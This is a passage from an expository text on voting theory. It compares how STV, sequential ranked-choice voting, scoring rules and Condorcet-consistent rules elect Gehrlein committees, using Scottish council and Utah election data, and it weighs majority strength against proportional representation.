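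### A simulation that would separate the causes

Unequal candidates, party groups and a left–right order can each close most or all of the gap in a suitable model, so the Scottish total can't tell us how much each contributes. A simulation could, if it changed one feature at a time. It would use the dimensions of a typical ward, with seven candidates, three seats and about 4,800 voters, and count Gehrlein committees in four kinds of electorate:

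- voters who rank the candidates at random
- voters who agree that some candidates are better but share no other pattern, with differences in support that match those in real wards
- voters who group candidates by party or by position, when no candidate is more popular overall
- voters who do both

Each electorate would be counted twice, once with full ballots and once with ballots cut to the lengths that Scottish voters use. A further check would replace the names on each real ballot with randomly chosen names, keeping only the ballot's length. Any remaining advantage over full random rankings would then come from truncation.

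Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015) compared 54 single-winner voting rules on elections generated from IC, IAC, two models that place voters in a space and two sources of survey data. The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy's *Empirical analysis of ranked choice voting methods* compares single-winner methods on about 4,000 real elections and millions more generated from an American survey.

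No published study seems to have counted Gehrlein committees while varying these causes separately. In the closest work, Calver and colleagues place all voters on one line, where a committee always exists. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) mixes several Mallows models, each with its own randomly chosen reference ranking of 20 candidates, but tests whether too many voters prefer an outsider to the whole committee, rather than whether a Gehrlein committee exists.

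## Which voting rules elect the committee, and whether they should

Scottish wards nearly always have a Gehrlein committee but often elect a different group. The single transferable vote (STV), Scotland's method, elects the committee in 56.1% of the 1,052 contests where McCune and colleagues found one. Sequential ranked-choice voting, which several Utah cities use, would elect it in 97.3% of those contests from the same ballots.

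### How the two methods count

The quota for a seat under STV is the smallest whole number above n/(k + 1), which is 34 with 100 voters and two seats. When a candidate reaches it, all her ballots pass to the next name on them, at a reduced value so that together they are worth her surplus. If nobody reaches the quota, the candidate with the fewest votes drops out and his ballots pass on at their current value.

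Sequential ranked-choice voting fills one seat at a time by instant runoff, the single-seat form of STV. Officials repeatedly eliminate the last-placed candidate until someone has more than half of the remaining votes. They then delete the winner from all the original ballots and run a new instant runoff for the next seat. Every voter has a full vote on every seat, even if her favourite has already won one.

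The 2021 election in Genola, Utah, shows the difference. Robison had 197 of the 378 first places, Hughes had 93 and Lundberg 88. Of Robison's voters, 96 preferred Lundberg to Hughes and 86 preferred Hughes. When their ballots count in full, Lundberg beats Hughes by 184 to 179 and takes the second seat. Under STV the quota is 127, so Robison has 70 surplus votes, and each of the 197 ballots transfers at a value of 70/197, or about 0.36. Hughes then beats Lundberg by 123.6 to 122.1 and takes the second seat. Dodgson and the Proportional Representation Society disagreed over the same choice in 1884.

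The Utah cities of Payson and Vineyard adopted the sequential method in 2019. McCune and colleagues could find only a handful of earlier Australian elections that used it, most of them before 1948. Portland, Maine, used it in 2021 because the city charter required every winner to have a majority. The Utah officials left no explanation, but McCune and colleagues suspect the officials just wanted a quick way to extend instant runoff to several seats.

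### Why the sequential method rarely misses

If a Gehrlein committee exists, a member always beats an outsider in the final round of an instant runoff, because the last two candidates' totals are their head-to-head result. An outsider can therefore win a seat only if every member who doesn't yet have one has already been eliminated. This is unlikely for the first seat, when all the members are still in the race, and most likely for the last seat, when only one member is left and may have few first places.

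If there is only one outsider, the method can't fail, because at least one of the last two candidates is always a member. In simulations by McCune and colleagues, the success rate in such cases was between 99.5% and 100%, and tied counts probably explain why it was sometimes below 100%.

The table shows how often each method elects the committee when one exists. The random elections have six candidates and 1,001 voters.

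| Ballots | Seats | STV | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish councils | as elected | 56.1% | 97.3% |
| Scottish councils | 2 | 41.8% | 93.7% |
| Impartial culture (IC) | 2 | 53.4% | 83.7% |
| Impartial anonymous culture (IAC) | 2 | 51.7% | 83.8% |
| IC | 3 | 41.3% | 86.0% |
| IAC | 3 | 40.0% | 86.3% |

With two seats, the sequential method elects the Condorcet committee more often on Scottish ballots than on random ones, and STV elects it less often. STV probably does worse because the two strongest candidates often come from the same party, while STV usually elects people from different parties. It did so in 1,040 of the 1,070 two-seat counts, compared with 607 for the sequential method. In the eight Utah elections, the sequential method elected the Condorcet committee every time, and STV would have done so in five.

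### Rules that award points

Diss and colleagues studied five rules that give candidates or committees points for their places on the ballots. They illustrate the rules with an example of 22 voters, of whom four rank the candidates abcd, four adcb, four cbda, four bcda and six dbca. Pairwise majorities rank the candidates b, c, d, a, so the Gehrlein committee for two seats is {b, c}. The table also gives the results for STV and the sequential method.

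| Rule | Who wins the two seats | Winners |
|---|---|---|
| k-Plurality | the candidates with the most first places | {a, d} |
| k-Negative Plurality | the candidates with the fewest last places | {b, c} and {c, d} tie |
| Bloc | the candidates most often in voters' top two | {b, d} |
| k-Borda | the candidates with the highest Borda scores | {b, c} and {b, d} tie |
| Chamberlin–Courant | the pair with the highest total when each voter gives it the Borda score of her favourite member | {a, b} |
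| STV | see above | {a, b} or {a, c}, depending on a tie-break |
| Sequential | see above | {b, c} |

Three of these rules elect candidate a, the Condorcet loser. Fourteen voters rank a last, but the other eight rank a first, and eight is exactly the STV quota. There is good reason to elect a if the goal is to represent every large group, but none if the goal is to follow the majority.

The rules differ in the same way in larger samples. The next table shows how often each rule elects the Condorcet committee under IAC when one exists. Diss and colleagues assume very large electorates, and the rates for STV and the sequential method come from the 1,001-voter simulations, but electorate size makes little difference here.

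| Rule | 4 candidates, 2 seats | 6 candidates, 3 seats |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 94.4% | 86.3% |
| k-Borda | 86.0% | 81.7% |
| Bloc | 74.7% | 57.2% |
| STV | 63.3% | 40.0% |
| Chamberlin–Courant | 56.4% | 37.6% |
| k-Plurality | 54.3% | 33.8% |
| k-Negative Plurality | 54.3% | 32.1% |

Differences of a point or two in the last column mean little, because these simulated rates are only approximate.

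k-Borda does well because a candidate's Borda score is the total number of votes she gets in all her head-to-head contests. It can still miss the committee, because it counts the size of each result and includes contests between members. In the 22-voter example, c beats d by 12 to 10, but c gets only eight votes against b while d gets ten, so c and d have equal scores.

When k-Borda fails to elect the Condorcet committee, it usually gets only the marginal seat wrong. With four candidates and two seats, it elects the Condorcet winner in 99.6% of elections that have one, and the Condorcet loser in 0.4% of elections that have one. For k-Plurality, the figures are 91.2% and 15.5%.

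How often Chamberlin–Courant elects the Condorcet committee depends most on the number of seats. With one seat it is the same as the Borda count, and with six candidates it elects the Condorcet winner 84.6% of the time. With three seats it elects the Condorcet committee in 37.6% of cases, because it counts only each voter's favourite member of the committee.

### Rules that always elect the committee

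Some rules always elect a strict Gehrlein committee if one exists. The simplest gives the seats to the k candidates who win the most contests, since the members of such a committee always have the most wins. Aziz and colleagues note that nobody loses a seat under this rule when the council grows, because the order of the candidates doesn't depend on the number of seats. But candidates in a cycle often have equal numbers of wins, so the rule needs a tie-break.

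Kamwa compares six rules that always elect a weak Condorcet committee when one exists. Each member of such a committee beats or ties every candidate outside it. Thomas Ratliff proposed two of the rules in 2003, Coelho added two in 2004, and Kamwa adds two more. Each rule measures how far committees are from meeting this condition and elects the closest one, so the rules differ only when no committee meets it.

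An example that Kamwa takes from Ratliff has 33 voters: six rank the candidates abcd, five bcda, ten cdba, one bacd, ten adbc and one dcab. Candidate a beats each rival by 17 to 16. The other three form a cycle with much larger margins: b beats c by 22 to 11, c beats d by 22 to 11 and d beats b by 21 to 12. A Condorcet committee therefore exists for one seat but not for two or three.

| What the rule minimises | Proposed by | Two seats | Three seats |
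|---|---|---|---|
| Total margin by which members lose to outsiders | Ratliff | {a, b} | {b, c, d} |
| Swaps of neighbours on ballots that would remove those losses | Ratliff | {a, b} | {b, c, d} |
| Largest vote for an outsider against a member | Coelho | {a, b} and {b, c} tie | {b, c, d} |
| Number of contests that members lose to outsiders | Coelho | any pair with a | any three with a |
| Voters to delete | Kamwa | {a, b} and {b, c} tie | {b, c, d} |
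| Candidates to delete | Kamwa | any pair with a | any three |

With three seats, four of the rules leave out a, the Condorcet winner. The members of {b, c, d} each lose to a by one vote, three votes in total. Any committee of three that includes a loses only one contest, but by at least nine votes. Both of Ratliff's rules therefore elect a to a committee of two but not to a committee of three.

Of the six rules, only the one that counts lost contests is certain to elect a Condorcet winner. According to Kamwa's theorem, the rule that deletes candidates is also certain to do so, but in this example {b, c, d} ties for first place under it.

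In another of Kamwa's examples, adding a third seat to a two-seat council replaces both members under two different rules. There are 21 voters and five candidates: seven voters rank them aedbc, three aecdb, seven bcdea and four cdbea. Candidates b, c and d each beat both a and e by 11 to 10, so they are the Gehrlein committee for three seats. But they beat one another in a cycle by 14 to 7, so there is no Gehrlein committee for two. The rule that minimises the total margin of defeat then elects {a, e}, the two weakest candidates, and so does the rule that deletes the fewest voters. No contest is tied, so the problem isn't limited to the weak committees that Barberà and Coelho studied.

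Bubboloni and colleagues study two ways to extend the Simpson rule, which fills a single seat. A candidate's Simpson score is the number of votes she gets in her worst head-to-head contest, and the candidate with the highest score wins. The obvious way to extend the rule is to elect the k candidates with the highest scores, but this penalises a candidate for losing to another committee member. If every voter ranks three candidates abc and there are two seats, b and c both score zero, since nobody prefers b to a or c to b. So {a, b} and {a, c} tie, although everybody prefers b to c.

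For the same reason, the rule can fail to elect a Gehrlein committee that exists. If three of nine voters rank the candidates abdc, two dabc, and one each adbc, cabd, cbda and dbca, the Gehrlein committee is {a, b}. But b scores 2, because only two voters prefer b to a, while d scores 4, because d gets at least four votes in every contest. The rule therefore elects {a, d}, even though b beats d by 5 to 4.

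The other extension scores a committee by the fewest votes any member gets against any outsider. It is the same as Coelho's rule in the third row of the table, and it always elects the Condorcet committee when one exists. When none exists, it can leave out a Condorcet winner, which the simpler extension never does.

### A majority can take every seat

The main objection to all these rules is that electing the Gehrlein committee can leave a large minority unrepresented. McCune and colleagues give an example with two seats, in which 52 voters rank the candidates ABCD and 48 rank them CDAB. A and B each beat C and D by 52 to 48, so they are the Gehrlein committee, and the sequential method elects them. The 48 voters get neither of their top two choices. Under STV the quota is 34, so A and C are both elected on first places, and every voter is represented by their first choice.

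The effect is larger with more seats. Aziz and colleagues describe 1,000 voters electing ten of twenty candidates, where 501 rank the candidates in one order and the other 499 rank them in reverse. The committee is the first ten names in the majority's order. If two voters in the majority switched to the reverse order, all ten seats would go to the other ten candidates.

McCune and colleagues measure the drawback in two ways. A voter is unrepresented if none of her top k choices wins a seat, and fully satisfied if all of them do. A voter who lists fewer than k names is fully satisfied if everyone she lists wins. The table compares the Gehrlein committee with the STV winners.

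| Election | Seats | Unrepresented, committee | Unrepresented, STV | Fully satisfied, committee | Fully satisfied, STV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52–48 example | 2 | 48% | 0% | 52% | 0% |
| St Andrews, 2012 | 4 | 24.8% | 8.2% | 21.4% | 15.5% |
| Strathtay, 2022 | 3 | 15.3% | 1.3% | 54.5% | 10.4% |
| Lehi, Utah, 2021 | 2 | 47.1% | 39.1% | 20.0% | 3.3% |

In St Andrews, STV gave one seat each to the SNP, the Liberal Democrats, the Conservatives and Labour. The Gehrlein committee keeps Melville (Liberal Democrat) and Morrison (Conservative) but replaces McCartney (SNP) and Thomson (Labour) with two more Liberal Democrats, Sangster and Waterston. The three Liberal Democrats had 1,290 first places between them (29.2%), exactly as many as McCartney and Thomson had together.

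The sequential count shows how a party in the middle can win so many seats. Sangster had only 298 first places at the start, but 608 once Melville had won the first seat and been removed from the ballots. As other candidates dropped out, many of their voters preferred a Liberal Democrat to whoever else was left, and Sangster beat Morrison by 2,120 to 1,271 in the last round. Waterston won the third seat in the same way. McCune and colleagues suggest that a fourth Liberal Democrat might have taken the last seat too.

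In Strathtay the Conservatives won one of the three seats under STV, but the Gehrlein committee has no Conservative. The 15.3% of voters counted as unrepresented are those who listed only Conservatives. This understates the party's loss, since 34.9% of voters put a Conservative first. Only two Conservatives stood, so a Conservative voter who listed a third choice had to name a committee member and is counted as represented.

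Across Scotland, the sequential method and STV chose different winners in 485 of the 1,070 contests, usually differing in a single seat. STV elected candidates from more parties in 293 of those 485, and the sequential method never elected more parties than STV. STV left more voters unrepresented than the sequential method in 19 contests, but the gap was small, at most 13.3% against 11.0%, in a South Lanarkshire ward in 2012.

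Bubboloni and colleagues prove that no rule can always elect a weak Gehrlein committee when one exists and also always elect a locally stable committee when one exists. A committee is locally stable if no outsider is preferred to all its members by more than about n/(k + 1) voters. Their proof uses seven voters and two seats, with three ballots acdb, two bcda, one cdab and one cdba. The only Gehrlein committee is {c, d}, but three voters prefer a to both its members, and local stability allows at most two. The locally stable committees are {a, b} and {a, c}.

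### Shortlists, prizes and councils

Defenders of the definition reply that it was never meant for parliaments. If sports coaches vote on which three athletes in a league deserve a prize, the winners should be the best three, even if their styles are similar. In the 52–48 example, B has a stronger claim to a prize than C because more voters prefer B. The same goes for a shortlist, which is meant to keep the strongest applicants for the final decision.

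Aziz and colleagues argue for this division using ballots with a simple structure, such as a left–right line or a set of parties. The 52–48 ballots are single-peaked if the candidates stand in the order B, A, C, D. The Gehrlein committee is {A, B}, two neighbours on one side. A proportional method would spread the seats along the line instead. It could elect A and C, the favourites of the 34th and 67th voters from the left. This supports the division by showing which kind of committee each definition selects, but it doesn't show whether a council of neighbours governs better or worse than a mixed one.

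McCune and colleagues conclude that a city should decide whether it wants the best k candidates or proportional representation before it looks at particular methods. They found no sign that the Utah cities knew they were making this choice. Northampton, Massachusetts, did consider it, and in 2022 its committee on ranked-choice voting concluded that the sequential method was probably wrong for council elections and recommended STV.

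They allow that the sequential method might suit small, non-partisan towns where voters mostly agree and want the two or three best conservatives. The figures for Lehi, where nine candidates ran for two seats, support this only in part. The sequential method left 47.1% of voters with neither of their top two candidates, while STV would have left 39.1%. The methods differ more in the share of voters who got both, which was 20.0% under the sequential method and would have been 3.3% under STV.

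Even for a prize, electing the committee isn't the only reasonable aim. McCune and colleagues suspect that many theorists would prefer k-Borda, which rewards a candidate for large wins as well as narrow ones.

### Committees that most voters rank low

Diss and Mahajne call a candidate socially acceptable if at least as many voters rank her in the upper half as in the lower half. (With an odd number of candidates, the middle place belongs to neither half.) They show that every member of a Gehrlein committee can fail this test, because members may beat non-members only narrowly.

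Their example has nine voters, with two ballots each of abcd and cbad, and one each of cdab, bdac, cabd, adcb and bdca. Candidates a and c each beat b by 5 to 4 and d by 6 to 3, so {a, c} is the committee for two seats. But five of the nine voters rank candidate a in their bottom two, and five rank c there. Candidate b is in the top two on six ballots but gets no seat. A member can beat an outsider by being third on many ballots where the outsider is fourth, and the definition counts that preference as much as any other.

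Condorcet committees made up entirely of unacceptable members are rare in random ballots. Under IAC with four candidates, two seats and a large electorate, both members are unacceptable in 0.3% of the elections that have a Condorcet committee, and one is unacceptable in 26.6%. With six candidates, all members are acceptable in 87.1% of cases for two seats, 57.5% for three, 19.2% for four and 1.3% for five.

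Diss and Mahajne conclude that Condorcet committees are significantly exposed to unacceptability, but much of this is due to the number of seats. With six candidates, each voter ranks only three in the upper half, so at least two members of a five-seat committee are in the lower half of every ballot. A member is therefore in the upper half of at most 60% of ballots on average, and all five pass the test only if voters spread their upper-half places fairly evenly among them.

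Large margins rule the problem out. With four candidates and two seats, a voter who places a member in the upper half of the ranking can put her above both outsiders, while a voter who places her in the lower half can put her above at most one. If fewer than half the voters place her in the upper half, she is above fewer than 1.5 outsiders on average, so she can't get more than three quarters of the votes against each of them. Diss and Mahajne use this to show that at least one member is acceptable if every member gets more than three quarters of the votes against every outsider, but they require seven eighths for the whole committee to be acceptable. The argument applies to each member separately, so three quarters is enough for the whole committee too.

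Single-peaked ballots also protect small committees, those with fewer than (m + 1)/2 members. On such ballots, a candidate who isn't in the exact middle of the line is in a voter's upper half exactly when the voter prefers her to one particular candidate about half the line away. Committee members stand next to one another, so in a small committee that distant candidate is always outside the committee. The member beats that candidate, so a majority puts her in the upper half. A candidate in the exact middle is never in anyone's lower half. Larger committees always have at least one acceptable member.

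If ballots are single-crossing, only one member is guaranteed to be acceptable, whatever the size of the committee, and some other patterns don't guarantee even one. Suppose that four voters rank the candidates abcd, two bacd, two cbad, three dbac and four dcab, so that everybody puts d first or last. Candidate a beats b and d by 8 to 7 and c by 9 to 6, so a is the Condorcet winner, but nine of the 15 voters put a third.

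The objection about minorities still applies to committees that pass the test. In the 52–48 election, the committee {A, B} is socially acceptable because 52 voters put both A and B in their upper half, but the other 48 rank them last.
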